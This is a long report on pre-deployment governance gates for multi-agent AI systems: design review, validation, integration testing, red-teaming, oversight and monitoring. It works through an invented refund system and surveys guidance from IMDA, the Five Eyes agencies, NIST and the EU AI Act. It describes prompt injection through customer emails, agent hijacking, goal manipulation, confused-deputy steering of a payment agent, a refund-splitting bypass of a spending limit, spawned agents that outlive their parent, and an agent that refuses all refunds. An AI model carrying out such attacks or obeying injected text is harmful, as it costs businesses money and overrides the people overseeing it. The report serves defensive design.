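# Pre-deployment governance gates for AI agent systems: design review, independent validation, integration testing and red-teaming

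## What the gates are, in what order they come, and who asks for them

A governance gate is a decision point that a system may not pass until its builders have produced specified evidence and someone with the power to refuse has accepted it. Pre-deployment gates come between the first design of an AI system and the day it starts to act on real users, data and money. Systems of several AI agents need them because some of their actions are hard to undo and because agents that behave well alone can still fail together.

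An AI agent is a language model in a loop. The model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the result and plans again. A tool is any software that the model can call, such as a search of an order database or a payment service. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), finds no consensus on the definition of an agent, but it distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and its permissions on them. Autonomy is the degree to which it can decide for itself how to reach a goal. Gates have to examine both, since an agent with one dangerous tool and a lot of autonomy can do more harm than an agent with ten harmless tools.

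A multi-agent system has two or more agents that pass tasks, data or decisions to one another. Each transfer is called a handoff. Often one agent, the orchestrator, divides a task and assigns the parts. Designers choose this arrangement partly for safety because, as IMDA points out, they can set tools and permissions separately for each specialised agent, whereas a single agent would hold them all.

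In an invented example, a retailer wants to automate refunds with a system of four agents. An orchestrator receives each request and assigns the work. A reader extracts the order number and the complaint from the customer's email. A checker compares the case with the returns policy. A payment agent then sends the money, and can refund up to $200 without human approval. The system handles 10,000 requests a month, and the retailer accepts wrong refunds on at most 1% of them, or 100 a month. If each of those errors cost the full $200, the retailer would lose $20,000 a month and still be within its limit.

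Before launch, the retailer runs the system in staging, a copy of the live environment without real users. After launch, the system is in production, where a mistake costs somebody money. Anyone with an email account can send text to the reader, the first agent in a chain that ends in a payment.

### The six gates

Sima Bagheri's *Multi-Agent Governance Framework*, an open-source document for organisations that run such systems, sets out six gates.

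| Gate | Timing | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design review | Before development | Documented agent roles, trust model and failure modes |
| Individual agent validation | Before integration | A validation result for each agent |
| Integration testing | Before staging | Results of end-to-end scenarios, including failure injection |
| Red-teaming | Before production | Results of adversarial scenarios: prompt injection, agent hijacking, goal manipulation |
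| Human oversight check | Before production | Defined human review points on all high-risk decision paths |
| Monitoring activation | At deployment | Configured monitoring of each agent and of the whole system |

At the design review, the retailer's reviewers work only from documents. They might check that only the payment agent can reach the payment service, and that someone has considered what happens when the checker is wrong. Individual agent validation comes next. With no other agent connected, testers give the reader agent a batch of emails whose correct answers are already known, and compare its answers with those. Integration testing then runs whole requests from email to payment. It includes failure injection, in which testers cause a fault on purpose. They might switch off the checker and see whether the payment agent waits or pays anyway.

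In red-teaming, people or programs act as an attacker. They may try prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In this example, the text is in a customer's email. Agent hijacking occurs when the attack leads an agent to use its tools for the attacker's ends. Goal manipulation is subtler, because the attacker leaves the agent's instructions unchanged but changes its goal, for example from applying the returns policy to keeping the customer happy. For the oversight check, the retailer shows where a person reviews a refund and what that person can stop. Monitoring begins when the system goes live.

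This scheme is one practitioner's work, not a standard. Bagheri maintains it alone and publishes it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and change it. Bagheri has mapped it to the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but this does not mean NIST endorses it. The table gives no approver for any gate, no pass criterion and no procedure after a failure, although Bagheri's framework does include numbers for live monitoring, such as an alert when an agent's error rate rises above 1%. The second gate requires each agent to be "validated independently", which could mean that testers examine each agent apart from the others, or that people who did not build the agent test it. Under the first reading, a retailer could use its own developers as testers.

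Human review points and the logging that monitoring depends on are part of the system's design. If the retailer first considers them in the week before launch, the builders have to add them to a finished system. It makes sense to use the late gates to check that earlier decisions still hold and that the controls work.

A second practitioner scheme, *Agent Blueprint Promotion Gates* (January 2026), is more specific. It has four gates, which lead from design to build, test, staging and production, and it assigns approvers and deadlines to each. Before staging, an agent must pass at least 95% of its test cases and have no critical or serious defects open. Borrowing such a threshold is risky. If the test cases resembled real requests and each failure meant a wrong refund, a 95% pass rate would let through 500 wrong refunds a month, five times what the retailer accepts. The scheme also has no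 gate for several agents working together, and its integration tests cover the connectors between a single agent and other software.

### Why the order matters

Some flaws, most clearly those in permissions, are easy to correct while the system is still a design. Suppose the design gives the agent that reads email access to the payment service, to avoid a handoff. At the design review, someone can fix this by deleting a line. After integration, developers must redo the instructions, credentials and tests that assumed the agent could make payments. After launch, a stranger may already have used an email to get the agent to send money.

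The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance of May 2026, contains a scenario close to the refund system. An organisation lets an agent sort support tickets and look up accounts. It adds a third-party scheduling component without thoroughly reviewing privileges and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises the component. The agent keeps using stored authorisation decisions when it should renew them for each request, and the attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. A competent reviewer could have found the broad access, the unchecked reuse of authorisation decisions and the weak separation between agents in a design document.

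The second reason for the order is that results for the whole system are hard to interpret without results for each agent. Suppose the retailer skips individual validation and runs 1,000 requests through the whole system, and 30 end in a wrong refund. The reader may have misread the emails, the checker may have used an old policy, the orchestrator may have sent cases to the wrong place, or a correct result may have lost a digit in a handoff. If the testers already know that the reader makes two mistakes in 1,000 emails, they can look elsewhere. Without such figures, they have to test the parts separately after all. A good overall result can also mislead, because errors sometimes cancel out. If the reader gets a purchase date wrong and the checker applies an expired deadline, the customer may still receive the correct refund.

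The later gates are still needed. IMDA recommends testing agents both individually and together, because some behaviour emerges only when agents collaborate, and individual tests cannot show how one compromised agent affects the others. A design review gives even weaker evidence of behaviour than individual testing. It can establish that the reader agent has no access to payments, but not that it understands a badly spelled complaint.

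### When to go back

Later gates reveal facts that earlier approvals did not take into account, so a team may have to repeat gates it has already passed. The table lists the gates in a single sequence, and a team under a deadline will go through them only once. Suppose a red team gets a $380 refund past the $200 limit by persuading the system to pay it as two refunds of $190. The natural repair is a limit per order, which changes the payment agent's permissions. The design approval, the payment agent's validation and the integration tests then all apply to an earlier version of the system.

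A workable rule is to return to the earliest gate whose evidence the change has invalidated and repeat the affected checks from there. If the system gets new permissions, it returns to design review. If an instruction for the email reader is reworded, that agent goes through validation again, and then the system repeats integration testing. The other three agents can keep their individual results as long as their inputs have not changed.

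*Agent Blueprint Promotion Gates* supports part of this. When a gate fails, the approvers record the reason, give the submitter specific repairs to make and can send the work back to the previous phase. The split refund would have to go back further than that, because the fault lies in the design and the testers found it much later. The scheme also permits conditional approval. In one example, an agent may proceed if someone completes its bias testing within seven days. That kind of condition suits a missing page in a manual, but not a test of whether strangers can make the payment agent pay, because the agent would proceed on a promise of testing rather than on evidence.

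Returning to an earlier gate takes extra work, so teams that dread it have a motive to call every change minor. IMDA added change management to the current edition of its framework because small changes can have disproportionately large effects, especially as a system grows more complex. The retailer therefore does better to decide which changes reopen which gate before anyone has a launch date to defend.

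### Where the idea comes from

Gates of this kind are older than AI agents. In the 1980s the management scholar Robert Cooper developed the stage-gate model for new products, in which a team works in stages and managers decide after each one whether to continue, stop, wait or send the work back. His concern was commercial, because companies kept spending money on products they should have stopped. Sending work back was a regular outcome from the start, though people who think of gates as a straight line tend to forget this.

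The other precursor is independent verification and validation, a practice from defence and space software in which a separate organisation checks the developers' work. NASA set up a facility for it in 1993, after the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and a review by the National Research Council. The engineering standard IEEE 1012 distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence, so an assessor who uses their own methods but depends on the developer for their budget is only partly independent.

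The idea of a decision at each gate comes from Cooper's model, and the distrust of evidence that comes only from the builder comes from independent verification. Neither solves a problem specific to agents, which is that an agent may handle the same email differently on two runs, whereas conventional control software mostly gives the same output for the same input. One successful run is therefore weak evidence, and IMDA advises testers to run tests many times and with small variations.

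### What official documents ask for

None of the official documents below prescribes the six gates as a sequence. Each partly overlaps with the gates, and most are not binding.

The May 2026 guidance comes from the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. It groups its advice into design, development, deployment and operation phases, and covers design, red-teaming, human oversight and monitoring at length. The agencies call for red-teaming before production in a sandbox, an environment closed off from live systems, and suggest chaos testing, a form of failure injection. They say less about validating individual agents. They advise evaluators to vary conditions, including whether other agents are present, but do not require a separate result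 for each agent before it is connected. They give no numerical pass thresholds, and a disclaimer describes the material as general advice.

The agencies also ask whether organisations should use agents for the task at all. This question comes before the first of Bagheri's gates, because Bagheri assumes the decision to build has been made. The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A retailer that took this literally would first have to argue that unsupervised refunds of up to $200 are low-risk, and could reasonably start with the $20,000 a month. IMDA likewise begins with the choice of suitable uses.

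Singapore's government launched its framework on 22 January 2026, according to the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). Version 1.5 followed on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and was updated on 5 June. The framework comes nearest to the middle of Bagheri's table. IMDA recommends limiting tools and permissions at the planning stage, testing single agents and the whole system, testing how agents respond to errors, requiring human approval at significant checkpoints, and rolling out gradually with monitoring. Its general advice on testing before deployment doesn't include a separate red-teaming stage. The framework covers attacks mainly in case studies, such as a trial in which hidden instructions on external websites could redirect an agent. The ministry calls the framework guidance, and organisations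 don't have to follow it.

An international meeting of AI scientists, developers and officials in Singapore in May 2026 produced the principle of "validated deployment", which is closer to a gate than to a particular test. It treats deployment as a governed stage with criteria for release, update and withdrawal, which should be stricter for agents that have more autonomy, are more capable or work in more sensitive fields. It also calls for outside evaluators to verify that agents meet the criteria under realistic conditions. The meeting covered red-teaming, human oversight and live monitoring under separate principles. The participants agreed on good practice but had no power to impose it.

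In the United States the work is unfinished. NIST has started an AI Agent Standards Initiative that covers industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity, and has said that guidelines will follow. It has also proposed control overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses, including single-agent and multi-agent systems. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues a NIST series on how agents prove who they are and what they may do, a topic relevant to design review. On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on agentic systems, which can give red teams a common vocabulary. The draft is open for comment until 18 December.

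NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is further along. It uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence, because a recent executive order directs federal agencies to use that term, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The ten practices are voluntary and address mainly organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may also apply to those who deploy them. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they include assessing risk in a structured way before a deployment and starting only when leadership is satisfied, which amounts to a release gate. NSA and CISA had co-written the Five Eyes guidance five months earlier, so the same article is wrong to call this document the first government effort to inform designers and deployers about the risks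 of agents.

The practices focus on agents that depart from their task without anyone instructing them to. An unauthorised payment that the refund system made on its own would count as such an incident, but one that a customer obtained through prompt injection would not in itself, because the agencies treat an attacker's instruction as an instruction. A retailer that prepared only for incidents under this definition would therefore overlook prompt injection, the attack to which its public inbox most exposes it.

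Only the European Union's AI Act has the force of law, and it covers only some systems. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to test them before putting them on the market or into service, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand, which serve as pass criteria. Other articles require human oversight, record-keeping, resistance to attack and monitoring after release. The Act does not require anyone to validate each agent separately or to red-team a high-risk system, and it lets the provider set the thresholds.

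These duties do not apply yet. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Under the new timetable in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products. The substance of the rules is largely the same. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes the Act's risk-based approach as unchanged.

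| Source | Gates with clear counterparts | Weak or missing | Legal force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Design, red-teaming, oversight, monitoring | Separate validation of each agent; full system test as its own stage | None, general advice |
| IMDA | Design, individual and joint testing, oversight, monitoring | Red-teaming as its own stage | None, guidance |
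| Validated deployment principle | Release decision, outside evaluation | The order of checks; attacks, oversight and monitoring fall under sister principles | None |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Risk assessment, leadership approval, monitoring | Separate validation of each agent; a sequence of gates | None, voluntary |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Testing before release, oversight, monitoring | Validation of each agent; mandatory red-teaming | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |

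Even the Act's high-risk rules would probably not cover the refund system, because deciding on returned goods is not among the listed fields. Consumer, payment and data protection law still applies but prescribes no gates. The obligation to hold them would have to come from the retailer's own policy or from a contract, for instance with a payment provider or the supplier of the agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop wanted stronger contract terms on vendors' responsibilities and incident notification. A contract that requires "red-teaming before production" but sets no pass criterion gives the retailer little to enforce.

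## Design review: roles, permissions, trust between agents and expected failures

At the design review, reviewers first decide whether to use agents at all. They then work out how much harm the system could do, what each agent may access, who may give it instructions and how it is likely to fail. This order saves effort because a retailer that chooses a fixed workflow, for example, has no permissions between agents to review.

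### Whether the task needs agents

A fixed workflow is a sequence of steps that programmers have written in advance. It may still use a language model, for example to pull the order number out of an email, but the model doesn't choose what happens next. IMDA advises that such workflows serve some tasks better than agents do. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists using fixed workflows instead of agents among its safeguards against cascading failure, in which agents accept and build on another agent's error. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also suggest reducing or dropping low-value processes. For example, a retailer could avoid much of the email reading by letting customers pick a reason from a menu on the order page.

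Reviewers get better answers if they ask about each agent separately. The reader needs a language model because customers write in their own words, but it can extract an order number and a complaint in a single call, without a loop. The checker only has to compare two dates to tell whether a customer wrote within 30 days of delivery, but deciding whether a description amounts to "damaged on arrival" takes judgement. If every request goes from reader to checker to payment, a few lines of code can replace the orchestrator. The payment agent is the hardest to justify, because ordinary payment software already sends approved amounts to known cards.

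The builders may answer that real cases are messier because customers leave out order numbers, one order contains three returns, or a card has expired. The retailer can check this by counting how many of 200 past requests a fixed workflow would have settled. If it would have settled 180, the design should send only the remaining tenth to agents. The rest of the example assumes that the builders have made their case for all four.

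Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that organisations rarely connect several agents on purpose. The customer-facing systems that the companies described had a narrow scope and often only one agent active at a time.

Builders sometimes add agents for safety, such as a second checker that must agree with the first. If each checker wrongly approves 2% of requests and their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly approve 0.04%, or 4 requests in 10,000. If they always make the same mistakes, both will wrongly approve 200 in 10,000. Language models tend to make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) offers a method for testing whether redundant agents help, which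 also accounts for possible failures in the rule that combines their answers. At the design review, reviewers need only withhold credit for a second checker until the builders can show that its errors differ from the first one's.

### Setting the risk tier

A risk tier determines how much freedom an agent gets and how much evidence it needs to pass the later gates. IMDA's framework includes a case from Dayos, an automation software company that replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent. Before launch, Dayos scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake by the agent would be, whether someone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

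About 60% of tickets fell into the lowest tier, such as password resets, access requests and status enquiries. The agent handles these without an engineer. It proposes a solution, the user confirms or objects, and the agent adjusts until the ticket closes. Every two weeks a reviewer audits a sample of the agent's recorded reasoning. Another 30% are moderately severe and only partly reversible, such as updates to the chart of accounts or failed connections between systems. For these, the agent diagnoses the fault and writes up a fix, but an engineer has to approve it before anything runs. The agent does not work on the last 10%, which includes production deployments, security changes and changes to permissions.

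The case offers a useful method but is weak evidence that the tiers are right, because IMDA reports savings of $121,000 a year in licence costs but no error rates or scoring thresholds. Dayos's classification of access requests as fully reversible also looks doubtful. An engineer can withdraw access but cannot make someone forget a salary file they have already read. Reviewers should therefore ask whether they can undo an action's consequences as well as the action itself.

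The retailer also could not adopt the user confirmation used in the lowest tier. An employee who asks for a password reset wants it to work, so their confirmation is evidence that it did. But a customer who has just received $180 for a $40 kettle will confirm the payment even though the amount is wrong.

On Dayos's three questions, the refund system gives mixed answers. A single wrong refund costs at most $200. IMDA counts payments among irreversible actions, however, and a retailer that has sent money to a dishonest customer will rarely see it again. Human review is possible but expensive. At three minutes each, 10,000 requests take 500 hours a month, the work of about three full-time employees. It makes sense to give each action its own tier:

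- The payment agent may refund up to $200 to the card that paid for the order, and staff audit a sample.
- A person approves anything above $200.
- No agent may change the account that receives a refund.

The limit per refund does little to cap total losses. If an attacker or a bug made the agent pay the maximum on all 10,000 requests, the retailer would lose $2 million in a month. Suppose genuine refunds average $45, or about $15,000 a day. A daily cap of $20,000 in the payment service would then leave room for normal business and stop a runaway agent within a day. Reaching the cap would also delay some genuine refunds, but the retailer may well prefer that to larger losses.

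*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates severity by four criteria. One of them, which Dayos did not use, is whether anyone can detect the failure before it causes harm. This matters a great deal for refunds, because customers complain when they get too little but mostly keep quiet when they get too much. The paper's ratings are illustrative judgements that have not been empirically validated. A retailer's scores will also be unvalidated judgements, so the review should record who gave them and why, and allow later test results to overturn them.

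### Classifying the agents and drawing the map

Bagheri's *Multi-Agent Governance Framework* classifies each agent by role, trust level, autonomy, risk class and data access. For the refund system, the classification might look like this.

| Agent and role | Autonomy | Access | Risk | Trust in its output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orchestrator | Chooses the next step, cannot approve or pay | Reads and updates case records | Medium | Limited, since it handles text from emails |
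| Reader (executor) | One task, no choice of steps | The incoming email only | Medium | Low, since strangers write its input |
| Checker (validator) | Applies the policy, refers unclear cases to staff | Reads orders and policy, writes approvals | High | Accepted only as a signed approval |
| Payment agent (executor) | Sends approved refunds, handles failed payments | Reads approvals, calls the refund function | High | Accepted only with a confirmation from the payment service |

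The checker belongs in the high-risk class even though it never handles money, because a wrong approval costs as much as a wrong payment.

The last column differs from Bagheri's diagram, which gives the orchestrator and the validator high trust and the other internal agents partial trust. A single label per agent combines trust in where the agent came from with trust in what it reads. The retailer built its orchestrator and can trust where it came from, but much of what the orchestrator reads began as a customer's email. IMDA recommends taint tracing, which means following untrusted data through every workflow it can reach. In the refund system, the email text reaches the reader, then the orchestrator, then the checker. Passing through another agent doesn't make the text safe; it stops being dangerous only where ordinary code turns it into a value that the code can verify, such as an order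 number that exists in the database and belongs to the sender.

With the agents classified, reviewers can draw the map of who may send what to whom.

| From | To | Permitted content | Check on arrival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer | Reader | An email | None possible; the reader treats everything as data |
| Reader | Orchestrator | Order number, item, reason from a fixed list, quoted complaint | Code confirms the order and its owner |
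| Orchestrator | Checker | Case number | The checker loads the order itself |
| Checker | Approval store | Order, item, amount, expiry time | Only the checker's identity can write here |
| Orchestrator | Payment agent | Case number | The payment service looks for a matching approval |

Any connection missing from the map is forbidden. The reader agent cannot contact the payment agent, and the orchestrator sends the payment agent a case number, not an amount. If the orchestrator misinterprets a case, it can delay a refund or request one that nobody approved, but it cannot set the amount.

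The map assumes structured handoffs, in which agents fill in fixed fields instead of writing each other messages. Reid and colleagues give the example of a travel assistant. A contractor asks for a flight to a conference, the assistant passes the request on in a sentence, and a booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office. It books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the assistant had used a form, the departure airport field would have been empty, and the booking agent would have asked for the airport. An empty purchase date in the refund system should likewise stop the case.

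Handoffs deserve this attention because many failures arise there. In a study by Cemri and colleagues that Reid and colleagues cite, about one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), an empirical study, locates many faults at the boundary between a model's reasoning and conventional program logic. In the refund system, for example, if the payment service expects cents and an agent writes 40 for a $40 refund, the customer receives 40 cents. A field called "amount_in_cents" that accepts only whole numbers, with a check against the order price, prevents this more reliably than a reminder in the agent's instructions.

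IMDA recommends fixed fields partly because they reduce the chance that unintended instructions pass between agents, but the quoted complaint still gives the checker a stranger's words. A completed form can also be wrong, because the schema doesn't check whether the date the reader supplied is correct.

### Permissions and identities

Least privilege means giving each agent only the access its task needs. Reviewers should ask for permissions to be stated as specific actions, such as "read one order by its number", because "access to the order database" could cover reading one order or deleting all of them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person who asked. IMDA adds that permissions should be limited to a period or session, that agents should not be able to pass them on,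 and that users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have.

Permissions also need checking in combination, because reading strangers' emails and making payments are each manageable until one agent can do both. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend separating duties among roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator" (the agent that acts on the outside world). The retailer's design follows this pattern and adds the checker, so that no agent can both approve a refund and pay it, a rule companies have long applied to employees who sign cheques.

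These limits are enforceable only if other software can tell the agents apart. If all four agents share one access key, the payment service cannot distinguish the reader's requests from the payment agent's and has to accept both. After a wrong refund, the logs show that the refund system paid, but not which agent made the call. The agencies therefore advise builders to give each agent its own cryptographic identity, keep a registry of authorised agents and refuse any agent or key missing from it. IMDA wants each identity tied to an accountable person, department or supervising agent. Identity checks will not stop a payment agent under an attacker's influence, because it will still present valid credentials.

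The design should also state whether the orchestrator may create new agents. If it may, the design must explain what permissions they receive and what happens to them when the orchestrator stops. Reid and colleagues describe agents that keep running unsupervised after the agent that launched them has shut down. The refund system does not need temporary agents, so its design can forbid them.

### Why a block is stronger than an instruction

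To keep the reader agent away from payments, a team can write "never issue refunds" in its instructions or withhold the credentials for the payment service. The model may misread the instruction, lose track of it in a long conversation or give more weight to a cleverly written email. If the agent has no credentials, the payment service will refuse the call even if the model tries to issue a refund.

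An instruction that holds in 99.9% of attempts to get round it can still fail under repeated attempts. Someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63), and real attackers also learn from their failures. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* to safeguards in which a second model screens the first one's actions. Such screening makes violations less likely, which may be enough for a tone-of-voice rule, but it can't guarantee that none will occur.

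Their alternative is to intercept every tool call outside the agent and compare it with written rules. They distinguish four kinds, which would look like this for refunds:

- A blocklist forbids a flow, such as any payment to a card other than the one used for the order.
- A mustlist requires one, such as an entry in the refund ledger after every payment.
- An allowlist lets safe actions proceed, here refunds of up to $200 with a matching approval.
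- Confirmation rules send the remaining cases to a person, such as refunds above $200.

Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a calendar agent that might, without any attacker involved, move a work meeting to make room for a medical appointment and then reveal the reason in an email to colleagues. They described the agent, its tools and the rules in Alloy, a language for formal models, and had software search all sequences of steps up to a certain length. The search soon found private data leaking into emails when there were no rules, but found no leak once the rules were applied. The agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people under those rules.

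This proof is about a model of the system. The researchers were still planning an engine to enforce the rules on real agents, and the guarantee holds only if private data and the tools that can send data out are labeled correctly. But reviewers can use the same standard: the design should name the software that blocks each high-risk action, and an instruction in a prompt is not enough.

Access controls also have limits. The retailer can remove the refund function from the reader, the orchestrator and the checker, but the payment agent needs it, and someone else may be able to steer that agent.

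### Finding the confused deputy

A confused deputy is an agent that uses its own permissions to carry out a request from someone who lacks them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. Other agents come to rely on it. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed each action under its own name.

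Conventional programs can make the same mistake, but language models are especially prone to it. Reid and colleagues point out that developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever is prompting them, so an agent tends to treat a request from another agent as approved. An ordinary permission table doesn't show the flaw. Both rows look correct, because the payment agent should have the refund function and the reader shouldn't.

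Reviewers find it by working backwards. They take one powerful permission, ask who can trigger it, then ask who can influence that agent, and continue until they reach people. For the refund function, the traces would include these:

- refund function ← payment agent ← orchestrator ← reader ← anyone with an email account
- refund function ← payment agent ← checker's approval ← returns policy ← staff who can edit the policy page
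- refund function ← payment agent ← checker's approval ← delivery records ← the courier company
- refund function ← payment agent ← its instructions ← developers who can change them

Each trace ends with someone who can affect a payment, and reviewers ask whether that person should be able to. Customers may request a refund but not authorise one. An employee who edits the policy page may never have thought of it as a payment control, although changing "30 days" to "300 days" would release a lot of money. Teams usually know about the email path but are more likely to miss the policy page, which had always been harmless text.

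Next, reviewers look for the point on each path where something independent checks the request. Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing the authority at every delegation and checking it again at each privileged action. In the refund system, the payment service would make that check before paying. It would pay only if it found an unexpired approval for this order, item and amount, written under the checker's identity, and it would mark the approval as used. A false message to the payment agent then couldn't cause an unapproved claim to be paid.

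The checker also reads the customer's complaint, so it could become a confused deputy itself. Before the checker's judgement counts, ordinary code should therefore confirm that the order exists, the sender placed it, nobody has refunded it yet, and the amount does not exceed the price. A customer could still lie convincingly about a broken kettle. Human clerks face that too, and the retailer can accept it as residual risk, the risk left after all controls are in place. The review only has to establish that these paths exist and have checks on them. Red-teaming covers how attackers exploit trust between agents.

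### Listing failures part by part

The failure-mode table comes from an engineering method called failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Reviewers list how each part of a system could fail, why, and with what effect. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts the method to AI by linking each failure to its cause, to a signal that would reveal it and to a control. The sources of failure it lists include data, models, tools, human processes and attackers, and it adds communication failures for multi-agent systems. A gate also needs a test and an owner for each row. One row for the payment agent might read as follows.

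| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Failure mode | The agent pays the same refund twice |
| Cause | The payment service pays but its reply times out, and the agent tries again |
| Effect | The customer receives up to $200 too much and probably doesn't report it |
| Signal | Two payments with one case number |
| Control | The payment service rejects a second payment for the same case |
| Test | Suppress the reply after a successful payment; exactly one payment must appear in the ledger |
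| Owner | Head of payments |

Traditional FMEA often scores severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies them into a priority number. For agents, the frequency score is mostly a guess at this stage. *More Agents, More Reliable?* makes a related point about an established method for tracing hazards through a system, which takes its failure probabilities from data sheets. Unlike a valve, an agent has no such sheet. For now, the retailer can rank rows by severity and difficulty of detection, then add frequencies after testing each agent.

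People filling in a blank table tend to write obvious entries such as "the model makes a mistake". The risk factors in Reid and colleagues' report can help them write better ones. These factors include agents that share the same underlying model and therefore its blind spots, a system in which nobody compares the final result with the original task, and information spread over so many agents that no record contains the whole case. IMDA mentions a conflict that a retailer might easily create, in which a support agent offers refunds to close complaints quickly while another agent blocks the refunds to protect revenue.

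### Listing failures by control action

A table organised by parts has trouble with failures in which every part works. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) was made for these. It treats a system as a hierarchy of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend it for agentic systems, together with a security version called STPA-Sec, because security risks often arise from interactions between components. Reviewers would take these steps:

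1. Name the losses that matter. The retailer loses money, or a customer doesn't get money they are owed.
2. Name the hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to a loss under bad conditions, such as "the system pays more than the policy allows".
3. Draw the control structure. The orchestrator directs the payment agent, which directs the payment service, and confirmations travel back up.
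4. Take each command and ask when it would be unsafe. These cases are the unsafe control actions.
5. Work out how each could come about, and write a constraint that prevents it.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies the method to advanced AI, derives system-level constraints by inverting the hazards. "The system pays more than the policy allows" becomes "the system must not pay more than the policy allows". This constraint is too general to test, so most of the work is in the fourth and fifth steps.

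The STPA handbook by Nancy Leveson and John Thomas (2018) divides unsafe control actions into four types: a controller fails to give a needed command; gives one that is unsafe in the circumstances; gives one too early, too late or in the wrong order; or stops one too soon or continues it too long. For the command "send refund", the agent might never pay an approved customer, pay without an approval, or pay before the warehouse has received the goods. Duration hardly applies to a single payment, so reviewers can note that and move on.

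| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Unsafe control action | The payment agent sends a refund for a claim that has changed since its approval |
| How it could happen | The checker approves $40 for a kettle. The customer writes again and adds a $140 toaster. The orchestrator updates the case to $180 but keeps the approval |
| Constraint | An approval is valid only for the items and amount that the checker saw |
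| Enforced by | The payment service, which compares the payment with the approval |
| Test | Change the amount between approval and payment; the service must refuse |
| Owner | Lead developer of the refund system |

Every agent in this scenario worked as intended. The reader interpreted both emails correctly, the checker made the right decision given the information it had, the orchestrator kept the case up to date, and the payment agent paid an approved case. A reviewer who examined the agents one at a time could easily have missed the problem.

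Doshi and colleagues use a lighter adaptation for agents. They start by listing everyone the system affects, then write down what each person values and turn each value into a possible loss. In their calendar example, the user could lose privacy and the other guests could miss timely news of changes. The retailer's list would include honest customers, whom a team preoccupied with fraud may forget. A payment agent that refused every refund, including those owed to honest customers, would pass a review that checked only for wrong refunds.

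STPA takes a lot of work, and a small retailer doesn't need it for every agent. It could write a failure-mode table for all four agents and reserve STPA for the commands that approve or pay. Neither method can show that a list is complete. Both depend on what the reviewers can imagine, so it helps to include someone from customer service who has seen what people try.

### What the gate produces and when to send a design back

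Bagheri's gate requires documents on roles, the trust model and failure modes. For a reviewer to reach a decision and for later testers to use it, the file needs somewhat more:

- the reasons for using agents, with the count of past requests that a fixed workflow could not settle
- the risk tier of each action, with the scores and the people who gave them
- the classification of the agents, the map of permitted handoffs and the fields in each handoff
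- a list of permissions for each agent identity, and a backward trace from every high-risk permission
- the failure list, with a control, a test and an owner in every row
- a statement of the residual risk, signed by someone who has the authority to accept the loss

IMDA stresses that some risk always remains and that the organisation has to decide whether it is tolerable. The manager whose budget pays for wrong refunds should sign off on that decision, because a developer who signed would be accepting a risk to someone else's budget.

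Reviewers should send a design back without much discussion if it has any of these defects: one agent can both approve and make a payment; a permission has no task that needs it; a high-risk action has no control except an instruction to the model; an action can be traced back to a person who should not be able to trigger it, with no check along the way; or a severe failure has no control, or only one that nobody knows how to test. Repairing any of these would change the architecture, so conditional approval is not enough, though it is enough for a defect such as a missing name in the owner column.

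Superficial design reviews often produce complete paperwork. The most common sign is a list of expected failures without owners or tests, because no one will act on it and no later gate will check it. Another is a list so generic that it would still make sense if "refund" were replaced with "hotel booking" throughout. Identical severity scores suggest that someone filled in the column all at once without assessing each failure. If the reviewers never asked for a change, the design may have been excellent, but it's more likely that they met after the builders had finished and felt unable to object.

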